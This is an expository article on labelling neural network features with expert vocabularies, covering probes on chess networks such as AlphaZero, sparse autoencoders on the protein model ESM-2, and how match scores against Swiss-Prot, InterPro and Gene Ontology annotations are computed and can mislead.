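# Expert domain ontologies as reference vocabularies for labelling neural network features

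## Features, labels and expert vocabularies

In biology and computer science, an ontology is a list of concepts with defined relations between them. For example, a kinase is a kind of enzyme, and the mitochondrial membrane is part of the mitochondrion. Specialists build ontologies so that they can file their findings under the same terms. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks also use concepts that experts have already defined, whether in a full ontology or a simpler list, as a reference vocabulary for naming what goes on inside a network that works in the same field, such as a chess program or a model of protein sequences.

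A neural network does not come with labels for what it has learned. ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, learned by predicting missing amino acids in the sequences of natural proteins. In its smallest version, each of six layers represents each amino acid as 320 numbers, called activations. The model's predictions depend on these numbers, but nobody chose their meanings. A biologist who wants to rely on the model cannot tell from them whether it is responding to a zinc-binding site or to a quirk of its training data. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, hope that labels will expose such spurious correlations and point to biology that human analysis has overlooked.

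### Neurons, probes and sparse autoencoders

Labelling individual neurons, the basic units of a network that each put out one number per input, mostly fails. In the ESM-2 model that Simon and Zou studied, at most 46 of the 320 neurons in a layer clearly matched a known concept. Protein biology has far more than 320 concepts, and networks appear to fit them in by superposition, in which each concept corresponds to a direction (a particular mixture of many neurons) and each neuron takes part in many mixtures. A single neuron may then be active on several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use the word *feature* for any pattern inside a network that they can measure on any input, such as a neuron, a direction found by a probe, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder.

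A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that someone trains to read one concept off the activations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied probes to DeepMind's chess program, which had learned entirely from games against itself. For a concept with a numerical value, the probe computes

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{z} + b$$

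where $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of activations at one layer (16,384 of them in AlphaZero), $\mathbf{w}$ holds a weight for each activation, and $b$ is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept the result goes through a sigmoid function, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ until $g$ comes as close as possible to the concept's true value over many positions. A penalty on large weights discourages the probe from memorising its examples, and the score comes from positions kept back from training.

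The board already contains all the information about the king's safety, so the network can only put that information into a form that a simple predictor can extract. For comparison, McGrath and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw board, and others on random targets. They also grant that even an accurate probe shows correlation, not causation, since AlphaZero might represent a concept in a form the probe can read but never use it.

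A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no concept to start from. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{d_{\text{dict}}} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations for one input, which in the small ESM-2 has 320 numbers per amino acid. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, and $d_{\text{dict}}$ is the number of features in the dictionary. Each feature $i$ has a fixed vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, the same length as $\mathbf{x}$, and an activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, the amount of that vector used to reconstruct the input. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises the total activation, so nearly all the $f_i$ are zero for any one amino acid. Simon and Zou's SAEs had 10,240 features each, or 32 per neuron.

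Different training settings yield different dictionaries, so researchers have to choose among them. Simon and Zou trained twenty SAEs per layer and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with database concepts of the kind they then used for labelling. The expert concepts therefore influenced which features were available to label.

### From concept to model, and from feature to label

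Probes suit research that starts from a concept and looks for it in the model. When researchers work with SAEs or individual neurons, they start from a feature, check which inputs activate it, and look for a concept that covers those inputs to use as the feature's label.

Both approaches come from research on image classifiers. Network Dissection (2017) compared each unit of a classifier with images in which people had marked objects, materials and other concepts. McGrath and colleagues mention that this line of work found neurons for mountain tops and for snow. Concept activation vectors (2018) start from a concept instead of a unit. The user supplies example pictures of the concept, and a linear classifier finds the direction that separates them from other pictures. Been Kim, who led that work, is also an author of the AlphaZero study, whose probes adapt the method.

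A search that starts from concepts can leave some that a linear probe could not read from the model, while a search that starts from features can leave some unlabelled because no concept in the vocabulary matches them well enough. An unlabelled feature may be noise, a known concept missing from the vocabulary, or something new to the field, and a low match score does not show which.

### Scoring a match

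Suppose a feature is a candidate for the label "zinc-binding". Biologists' annotations, the database records that a concept applies to a given item, mark ten amino acids in the test proteins as zinc-binding. The feature is active on eight amino acids, six of them among the ten. Its precision, the share of its activity that falls on annotated amino acids, is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the annotated amino acids on which it is active, is 6/10, or 0.6. The F1 score combines the two:

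$$F1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 2 \cdot \frac{0.75 \cdot 0.6}{0.75 + 0.6} \approx 0.67$$

F1 falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does, so a feature cannot score well by being active everywhere or only on one safe case. But the score also depends on the quality of the annotations. If the two extra amino acids do bind zinc and nobody has recorded it, complete records would give a precision of 1, a recall of 8/12 and an F1 of 0.8, even though the network had not changed.

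The scores also depend on how matches are counted. One of Simon and Zou's features is active on just two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of amino acids long, so its precision is perfect but its recall is 0.011. They therefore count recall by domain. A domain counts as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it, which raises the recall to 1.0. This is fair to narrow features, but a high F1 no longer shows that the feature and the concept cover the same amino acids. Because SAE activations are continuous, they also had to choose a threshold above which a feature counts as active. They tried five thresholds for each pair of feature and concept, kept the one with the best F1, and checked the resulting matches on held-out proteins.

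For a concept with a continuous value, such as piece mobility in chess, the usual match score is $r^2$. It is 1 when a probe predicts the value perfectly and 0 when the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

Feature coverage is the share of a model's features that receive a label from the vocabulary, and concept coverage is the share of the vocabulary's concepts that match at least one feature. In Simon and Zou's work, at most 2,548 of a layer's 10,240 features (25%) matched some concept with an F1 above 0.5, and at most 143 of the 433 concepts (33%) had a matching feature.

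### The main vocabularies

Chess has the tidiest vocabulary. Programmers have long written human chess knowledge into evaluation functions, formulas that score a position. Stockfish, a leading free chess engine, has separate functions for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns and space, among others. McGrath and colleagues used the functions from version 8 as concepts and wrote 116 more, including ones for forks, pins and contested files. Each concept is a function from a position to a number. One of the simplest returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A computer can evaluate such functions on any position, and the researchers did so for every position in 100,000 recorded games. But the functions simplify human concepts. "Mobility" here means one programmer's formula, and a grandmaster may well mean something richer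 by the word.

Proteins have no such formulas, and the labels come from databases. The central one is the UniProt Knowledgebase, which has two very unequal parts. In one of them, Swiss-Prot, an expert curator has added and evaluated the information in each entry (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*). The information comes partly from experiments and partly from computational prediction. Curators weigh several kinds of evidence against each other: similarity to known sequences, domains, the protein's fold, its position in membranes, and the neighbourhood of its gene (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Generative reasoning emulating expert curation moves protein functional annotation beyond pattern matching*). The work is slow, and the release of 4 November 2026 had 576,073 Swiss-Prot entries, only 332 more than the previous release, though curators and their software had revised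 the annotations of 506,048 entries (UniProt, 2026). A study that labels features from Swiss-Prot therefore needs to name the release.

TrEMBL, the unreviewed part, is hundreds of times larger than Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part. UniProt (2026) gave its size as 202,556,314 entries in January 2026, but that number is out of date because the consortium has been shrinking the database. UniProt (2025) had announced it would keep only Swiss-Prot, the proteins of selected reference proteomes (representative protein sets for a species), and unreviewed entries with important extra evidence such as a 3D structure. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, found that of the roughly 200 million entries in the whole Knowledgebase on 20 January 2026, 58.8 million were marked for removal and 141.1 million were classed as retained. The removed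 sequences stay in an archive, without the annotations that make them useful for labelling.

Software writes the annotations in TrEMBL. Most of this software applies rules that extend verified findings to similar proteins, but Bateman and colleagues report that ProtNLM, a language model from Google, has also named more than 28 million proteins that had been "uncharacterized". This is a problem for labelling features, because when a protein model's features agree with names that another model wrote, no expert has checked either. Simon and Zou avoided the problem by taking their test proteins only from Swiss-Prot.

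InterPro sorts proteins into families and marks the domains and sites within them. It uses signatures, which are statistical models or patterns that recognise a family or domain in a raw sequence, and collects them from a dozen specialist databases. Curators check each signature for false positives and merge those that describe the same thing, so the CUB domain, which had a signature in four databases, has one InterPro entry. Blum, Andreeva and colleagues (2024), in *InterPro*, counted 45,899 entries, with hierarchical links between broad families and narrower ones. The number had grown to at least 49,674 by January 2026, on Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's count, and InterPro's *Release notes* (2026) record another 2,835 in June. Coverage is wide because a signature can be run on any sequence. In 2024, 96.8% of reviewed proteins and 81.8% of unreviewed ones matched at least one entry. Blum and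 colleagues had generated 3,887 of the entries with the help of a language model, and the website marks these as AI-generated and shows whether a curator has reviewed them.

The Gene Ontology (GO) is an ontology in the full sense, with defined relations between its terms. Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, count 39,906 terms: 10,155 for molecular functions (what a gene's product does), 4,052 for cellular components (where it does it), and 25,699 for biological processes (what larger task it serves). The relation *is_a* links a term to a more general one, so that "DNA-binding transcription factor activity" is a kind of "transcription regulator activity", and *part_of* links a step to its pathway or a component to its organelle. According to Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations*, assigning a term to a gene product also assigns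 all the term's parents through these links. One well-studied gene can therefore have many labels, from very specific to nearly uninformative, and a feature that matches one of them will often match several.

Each GO annotation also carries an evidence code. Gene Ontology's *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts these codes into six categories: experimental, phylogenetic (inference from related genes), computational, author statements, curatorial statements, and automatically generated annotations. A researcher who wants only well-supported labels can keep the annotations with experimental evidence. Aleksander and colleagues count 1,135,364 of these, from over 185,000 publications. The terms themselves also change. In three years the consortium added 768 terms and retired 4,173, about a tenth of the total, partly to remove redundancy.

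Materials databases, such as the well-known Materials Project, mostly hold numbers rather than the terms found in the biological databases. For each crystal structure, they list properties such as the formation energy or the band gap, which distinguishes insulators from conductors. Many of these values come from quantum-mechanical calculations rather than laboratory measurements.

| Vocabulary | Unit labelled | Who decides | What a missing label means |
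|---|---|---|---|
| Chess evaluation functions | Board position | Engine programmers and researchers, once, in code | Absent, by the function's own definition |
| Swiss-Prot | Protein, or amino acids within it | Expert curators | Nobody has recorded it |
| TrEMBL | Protein, or amino acids within it | Automatic rules and models | No rule or model produced it |
| InterPro | Protein, or a stretch of it | Signatures, which curators mostly vet | No existing signature matched |
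| Gene Ontology | Gene product | Curators and automatic pipelines, with an evidence code | Nobody has recorded it |
| Materials databases | Material or crystal structure | A calculation or measurement | Nobody has calculated or measured it |

The last column matters most for labelling. If the bishop-pair function returns 0, the position has no bishop pair, so a feature's activation there is a false positive for the label "bishop pair". But under Gene Ontology's open-world model, a missing annotation does not imply that the protein lacks the function. Curators can record a true negative with a NOT qualifier.

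The gaps in annotation are large. Bateman and colleagues report that about 17% of curated proteins have annotated metal-binding sites, compared with 3% of unreviewed ones. Some of the difference may reflect which proteins curators choose to study, but the UniProt team regarded the unreviewed entries as a large space in which to look for more sites. Even among reviewed proteins, a missing label can count against a correct feature. Simon and Zou found a feature that is active on a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif. All but one of the proteins on which it was highly active had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The exception counts as a false positive when calculating precision, but the InterPro entry for the same protein lists a Nudix motif.

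## Chess concepts as computable tests

Chess concepts can be labelled in every position, and AlphaZero is a demanding test of whether a network represents them. McGrath and colleagues chose it because it was trained without human games, whereas an image classifier may contain human concepts only because people chose the categories it learned.

### Probing AlphaZero

Of the 209 functions that McGrath and colleagues used as concepts, 93 came from Stockfish 8, all variants of 13 basic ones. There are versions for each side, for the difference between the sides, and for the middlegame and endgame. With White to move, for example,

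$$c_{\text{threats}} = c_{\text{threats, White}} - c_{\text{threats, Black}}$$

The 116 functions the researchers wrote themselves are more specific. One function returns 1 when an unpinned knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once (a fork). Another returns 1 when the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the side to move passed.

After removing duplicate positions from their collection of games, the researchers drew up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and tested it on about 30,000 others. For yes-or-no concepts they took equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so that a probe could not score well by always answering no. For a numerical concept, training finds the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and constant $b$ that minimise

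$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\left(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\right)$$

where $\mathbf{z}_n$ holds the activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the concept's true value. The first term is the average squared error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A penalty of this type pushes most weights to exactly zero, so the probe has to make do with a small fraction of the 16,384 activations.

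Making a probe sparse keeps it too simple to compute the concept itself, but can also make it miss information in the network. Suppose the network marks a queen that is open to capture by an activation at the queen's square. A sparse probe may keep weights only for the squares where players most often lose their queens, and so miss threats to a queen on other squares.

McGrath and colleagues trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this for copies of the network saved during a million training steps. They plotted each concept's scores by layer and training step, using colour for the score. They call this a what-when-where plot because it shows what the network has learned, when in training, and in which layers. The score is $r^2$ for numerical concepts. For yes-or-no concepts, it is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a perfect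 probe scores 1.

The grid includes two of the controls. Layer 0 is the raw board, and step 0 is an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network is a useful control because even random layers turn the board into many more numbers, which may improve a probe's score although the network has learned nothing. A third control, random targets, scored zero everywhere.

### What the probes found

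Stockfish's total score combines all its other functions into one evaluation of the position. Early in training, the probes could hardly predict this score. Their predictions began to improve after 16,000 steps, and from 64,000 steps onwards $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 after ten layers, so a linear formula accounted for over three quarters of the variation in the total score. The probes could predict many other concepts from about 32,000 steps. A second training run from a different random start gave matching plots.

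Probes sometimes did much better on one concept than on a related one. They could tell with high accuracy whether a player could capture the opponent's queen, but did relatively poorly on Stockfish's broader "threats" function, which adds up many kinds of threat using weights chosen by a programmer. AlphaZero may represent the same threats but weight them differently, or spread the information too widely for a sparse probe to detect. A low score on a composite concept therefore doesn't rule out high scores on its parts.

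In well-trained networks, the scores for threats, the difference in piece count and imbalance (Stockfish's comparison of the types of piece each side has) peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network either uses this information and then discards it or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed these concepts.

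Probes predicted some concepts poorly at every layer. One was the number of a player's pawns on squares of the same colour as their bishop, and a few others scored near zero throughout. Pawn concepts were over-represented among the failures. There are usually more pawns than other pieces, and a probe limited to a few activations may be unable to track them all, so these failures are only weak evidence that AlphaZero lacks the concepts.

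AlphaZero is not public. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the probing on open networks from Leela Chess Zero, a community project that trains chess programs the way AlphaZero was trained. They used eight concepts, among them mate threats and doubled pawns, and a set of random labels as a control. Their plots closely resembled those for AlphaZero.

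### Errors and evaluations

Among the worst 0.05% of the total-score probe's errors, McGrath and colleagues found 12 positions that the probe rated as better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, typically halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula can ignore unfinished exchanges because the engine's search plays them out before applying it. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to allow for the coming capture.

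In this case the mismatch pointed to something the network computes that the formula leaves out. This was the first combination of concept, layer and training step the researchers tried, so they had not searched for a good example. Even so, they expect many probe errors to be just failures of the probe.

They also asked how human concepts relate to AlphaZero's own evaluation. The network outputs a probability for each move and a value $v$ between −1 and 1 for the expected result. To predict the value from a list of concepts $\mathbf{c}$, they fitted

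$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^{T}\mathbf{c} + b)$$

where tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. When the list held only differences in piece counts, the weights settled after 128,000 steps close to the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine.

When McGrath and colleagues used six Stockfish functions instead, material and space were the first to gain significant weight. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps, and imbalance ended with almost no weight. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between versions of the program before he saw these results. He thought the version at 32,000 steps had a better grasp of material than the one at 16,000, and that the next improvement, by 64,000 steps, was mainly in king safety.

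The weights show how much each of the six concepts contributes relative to the others, but not how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the six explain together.

### Concepts that experts label by hand

Some strategic ideas are hard to write as a formula, but an expert can still say which positions show them. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) took six themes from 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. They trained probes for these themes on a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that plays at grandmaster level without search. They also had strong players label 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are useless. The table gives accuracies for the best of their three types of probe. In both columns, the probes were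 trained on standard chess.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe a drop of 10–20% on Chess960 and attribute it to memorised patterns. For these probes the drop was 4 to 11 percentage points, measured on only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. Some reliance on familiar positions is plausible, since the model itself plays far worse at Chess960, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

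They also found that accuracy fell to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18, and concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. Accuracy fell similarly for threats and imbalance in the AlphaZero probes. In both cases, linear probes could not show whether the network had lost the information or changed its form. The result shows that the labels fit the early layers better, but it does not establish what the deeper layers represent instead.

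### The board as an answer key for SAEs

Researchers who train an SAE on an ordinary language model have no list of the features it should find. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used board games to get one. Their chess model was a small language model trained to predict the next move from the text of 16 million human games. The text didn't include board positions, but 99.8% of the model's moves were legal, and linear probes could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. A good SAE trained on the same activations should therefore have features for the pieces too.

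The researchers defined board-state properties, functions that return 1 or 0 for statements such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece and 64 squares give 768 of them, and the researchers added some strategic ones, such as pins. Their first measure, coverage, finds the best match for each property and takes the average:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{i,\,t} F1(f_i, t; g)$$

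Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of properties, $f_i$ is a feature, and $t$ is the threshold above which the feature counts as active. This is an average of match scores, so it is not the same as concept coverage.

The second measure, board reconstruction, tests how well the features together can be used to reconstruct the position. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues identified the properties that each feature indicated with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a property held whenever at least one of its features was active, and used the F1 score to compare the predicted board with the real one.

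The best chess SAE scored only 0.48 for coverage but 0.85 for reconstruction. An SAE trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11 for coverage and 0.01 for reconstruction, so the result depended on what the model had learned. The two measures can differ this much when each feature detects a property in only some of the positions that have it. For example, if ten features each respond to a knight on f3 in a different tenth of the positions that have one, each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Its F1 is 0.18, so the property adds only 0.18 to the sum for coverage. But one of the ten is always active when there is a knight on f3, so the reconstruction is perfect.

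Linear probes scored 0.98 on both measures, so they could read nearly all the information about the board from the model. The SAE features failed to capture some of that information. A concept with no matching SAE feature may therefore still be present in the model.

The researchers used these measures mainly to compare SAEs. For instance, dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features had looked equally good by older standards, but the larger ones did better on the board-based measures.

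### Checking Leela's features with written rules

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies similar tools to a much stronger model, a version of Leela Chess Zero that reaches grandmaster level without search. Each of its 15 layers has an attention module, which moves information between squares, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes the information at each square. The researchers trained transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that use sparse features to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. A similar tool called Lorsa does the same for attention. Each method gives 16,384 features per layer.

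To check a label, researchers wrote a rule for which squares the feature should be active on and had a program compare those squares with the ones where it was active. A feature counted as active on a square if its activation there was above 10% of its maximum.

| Label, as a rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
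| Possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| Skewer (here, a check that costs the player a rook or queen) | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king's square | 100% | 8.6% |
| Starting square of the model's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The perfect score in the first row means little because that feature is in the first layer and the input already encodes which piece is on each square. The rule in the last row refers to the model's own output, so that row does not test an expert concept.

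A feature that responds only to a special case of the rule has high precision and low recall. The feature for squares of the king's colour never fires on a wrong square, but it fires on only about one in twelve of the right ones. Some condition missing from the rule must determine which ones. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to such coarse rules and to feature splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of what people regard as one concept.

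The skewer feature has an F1 of about 0.20 and the starting-square feature has one of about 0.03, so both would have stayed unlabelled under the cut-off of 0.5 that Simon and Zou used for proteins. Leaving them unlabelled would have lost information, because skewers are rare and the skewer feature's precision of 71.5% is far above chance. But the label "skewer" overstates what the feature covers, since it misses almost nine in ten positions that contain one.

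Lin and colleagues also asked three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, to score features from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations looked. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and Lorsa features 3.73, against 2.05 for individual MLP neurons. The players found most of the features fairly simple, with average complexity scores of 2.25 and 2.54 out of 5. The panel was small, but the gap between transcoder features and neurons was wide. The scores for consistency measure whether a person sees a common pattern in a feature's activations, so a feature can score well even if a given label for it is wrong.

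The published table lists 21 of the roughly 490,000 features in the transcoders and Lorsa modules. Lin and colleagues call the table non-exhaustive, and they chose features they could interpret, including several for a case study of a misjudged mate. The table shows that a grandmaster-level network has features close to chess concepts, but it can't be used to estimate feature coverage.

### What the concept list leaves out

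Chess suits this kind of research unusually well. Litman (2026) points out in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* that the legal moves in a position form a finite list, and that a strong engine can check the model's choice among them. But someone still has to define the concepts, and definitions vary. McGrath and colleagues define a knight fork as an attack on any two more valuable pieces. Litman counts only knight forks of king and queen, by a move that captures nothing and lands on a well-defended square. The puzzle database of the chess site Lichess uses the tag "fork" for an attack by any piece on any two targets.

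Litman's results depended on how a fork was defined. The model, Maia-3, takes a player's rating as an input and imitates human play at that level. Litman measured how far the computation behind a move shifted towards deeper layers as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. The shift was 0.51 layers larger for knight forks of king and queen than for the model's best other move, and 0.20 layers larger for puzzles with the fork tag.

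Using Stockfish's functions is also a choice, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that another engine, another version of Stockfish or a grandmaster would assess the same positions differently. They used version 8 because others had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. Stockfish's developers have since switched to a small neural network to evaluate positions.

The most serious omission is plans that take several moves. The 209 functions look at most one move ahead, to a possible capture, check or mate. None of them describes a minority attack, for example, in which a player advances two pawns against three over many moves to leave the opponent with a weak pawn. A feature that tracked this plan could match only parts of it, such as "space" or "isolated pawn", and might be labelled as one of those.

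The AlphaZero plots suggest that the list of concepts misses much of what the network computes. Most scores rise quickly through the early layers and level off by about layer 10 of 20. McGrath and colleagues infer that the later layers either select moves or compute things outside their concept set, and that understanding these layers will require new methods of finding concepts. Schut and colleagues later searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack.

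## Protein features matched to Swiss-Prot and InterPro

A program can check a chess concept in any position, but a protein label is checked against database records, which cover anything from one amino acid to several hundred. Simon and Zou's InterPLM, a preprint in 2024 and a *Nature Methods* article in 2025, turned Swiss-Prot annotations into yes-or-no labels that a program can compare with thousands of features. Later studies changed the model, the vocabulary or the rule for a match, and the number of matches changed too.

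### From Swiss-Prot records to match scores

Simon and Zou trained their SAEs on activations from the smallest ESM-2 model (8 million parameters) for 5 million randomly chosen proteins. To match features to concepts, they labelled every amino acid in 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, each shorter than 1,024 amino acids, with a 1 or a 0 for each concept. For example, if Swiss-Prot records a protein kinase domain from position 40 to position 290, those 251 amino acids get a 1 for "protein kinase" and the rest of the protein gets a 0. The labels also record which amino acids belong to the same domain, so the program can count whole domains as well.

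The concepts include active sites, binding sites, disulfide bonds, helices, chemical modifications, motifs and domains. The researchers kept the 433 concepts that had more than 10 domains or more than 1,500 amino acids in the half of the proteins used for validation. They did not score some kinds of Swiss-Prot annotation, including segments that cross a membrane, DNA-binding regions, protein families and Gene Ontology terms. A feature for membrane-crossing segments therefore had no concept of its own to match.

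Some features have much larger activations than others, so Simon and Zou rescaled each one to make its highest activation across the 50,000 proteins equal to 1. They then compared every feature with every concept at thresholds of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. In one layer, that makes 10,240 × 433 × 5, or about 22 million comparisons, some of which will score high by chance. To guard against this, they selected matches on 25,000 validation proteins and counted only those whose F1 also exceeded 0.5 on the other 25,000. However, they don't describe any step to keep related proteins in the same half, so a feature may pass the second test on close relatives of the proteins in the first.

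### Features narrower than their concepts

The feature for tyrosine recombinases shows how much depends on Simon and Zou's decision to count recall by domain. Their test set had 45 of these proteins. A recall of 0.011 from two amino acids per domain implies that the domains are about 180 amino acids long on average. Scored by amino acid, the feature has

$$F1 = 2 \cdot \frac{1.0 \cdot 0.011}{1.0 + 0.011} \approx 0.022$$

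which is far below the cut-off, even though the feature finds every recombinase in the test set and nothing else. Counting recall by domain, but precision still by amino acid, raises the F1 to 1.0.

A feature for a single conserved position can therefore get the same score and the same label as a feature for the entire domain. High recall is also easier to reach by chance when domains are long. A feature active at random on 1% of all amino acids would be active at least once in about 84% of domains 180 amino acids long, and only its low precision would show that these matches were due to chance.

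The cut-off of 0.5 doesn't demand much precision, though. When recall is 1 and precision is $p$,

$$F1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} > 0.5 \quad \text{whenever} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

so a feature can get a label when almost two thirds of its activity falls outside the concept. In the same way, a feature with perfect precision passes if it is active in just over a third of the domains.

Three features that Simon and Zou examined more closely show that a label can be too narrow. All three match the barrel-shaped domain of TonB-dependent receptors, which carry nutrients through the outer membrane of bacteria. Their F1 scores are 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first feature is specific to these receptors, but the other two respond to many kinds of beta barrel. If the third feature activates on every receptor, its precision is only 0.44, so more than half of its activity is on other proteins. "Beta barrel"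 would be a better label for it.

Labels can also be too broad. Another group of three features responds to the binding site of protein kinases. One is active on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, and the others are active on different spots near the loop. Matching them to the kinase domain cannot distinguish them, because a feature counts as a match if it is active anywhere in the domain.

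### Counting the matches

By this method, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 matching features in a layer, against at most 46 matching neurons. The SAE features covered 143 concepts and the neurons 15. (SAEs trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights matched none.)

Each layer has 32 times as many SAE features as neurons, so the gap between 2,548 and 46 is smaller as a share, at 25% of features against 14% of neurons. The scoring may also have missed some neurons. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and treated high values as active, so a neuron that marks a concept with an unusually low value could not match. The number of concepts matched is better evidence that SAEs help, because extra features for a concept that already has a match, such as kinases, would not raise it. However, having more features still gives each concept more candidates for its best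 match.

The 143 concepts appear to be the total for all six layers, because Simon and Zou's list of concepts that matched a feature in any layer has about that many entries. Roughly two thirds of the listed concepts are domains, and only a few are active sites or chemical modifications.

The number of labelled features is less clear. The 2,548 features are 25% of a layer, but the preprint also gives the share labelled by Swiss-Prot concepts as "less than 20%" across layers. The 25% may apply to the best layer and the lower figure to layers in general. Alternatively, 2,548 may be the number of feature-concept pairs, so that a feature with two matching concepts counts twice. The methods section describes a count of pairs, but the chart caption describes a count of features. Simon and Zou's abstract on bioRxiv gives only "thousands" of features and "hundreds" of concepts. On any of these readings,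 at least three quarters of the features in every layer have no label from Swiss-Prot.

When Simon and Zou replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model lost at most 1.6% of the performance it would have lost with the layer set to zero. The SAE therefore describes the model well, but this result covers all 10,240 features together and does not show how much the labelled ones contribute.

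### A larger model

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2, which supplies the input to the structure predictor ESMFold. They compared this version of ESM-2 with the 8-million-parameter one on 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, using dictionaries of 20,480 features.

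They trained two types of SAE. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest activations for each amino acid, here 100, and sets the others to zero, instead of penalizing total activation. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups, and each group has to reconstruct the activations without help from the features outside it. This should push broad concepts into the first group and details into the later ones. The table gives the number of concepts that at least one feature matched with an F1 above 0.5.

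| Type of concept | 3B, Matryoshka | 3B, TopK | 8M, Matryoshka | 8M, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains (256) | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions (55) | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Motifs (37) | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers (15) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All concepts, including other types (476) | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |

Concept coverage rises from 15–20% in the small model to 49% in the large one. The median concept's best F1 also rises, from below 0.1 to around 0.4, so the cut-off did not create the difference. Nearly all of the gain is in domains, which make up 123 of the 138 additional concepts the large model matches with TopK SAEs. Few motifs match in either model. They are short, so counting recall by domain helps them much less.

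Parsan and colleagues attribute the gain to the size of the model, but the SAE settings may account for some of it. The SAEs for both models were allowed 100 active features per amino acid, but the small model has only 320 activations per amino acid, while the large one has 2,560. When an SAE can use 100 features to describe 320 activations, training does little to make it describe them with a few meaningful features.

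Simon and Zou's results suggest that such choices matter. They matched 143 of 433 concepts, or 33%, in the same protein model where Parsan and colleagues matched 72 to 95 of 476. Simon and Zou used a different type of SAE and a different list of concepts, chose their SAEs for agreement with Swiss-Prot, and appear to have counted concepts over six layers. Any of these differences could have changed the count.

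The large model's Matryoshka SAE had 2,677 matching pairs of features and concepts, so at most 13% of its 20,480 features received a label. That is about half the highest share that Simon and Zou reported for the small model, although the large model's features matched far more concepts.

### Protein families as labels

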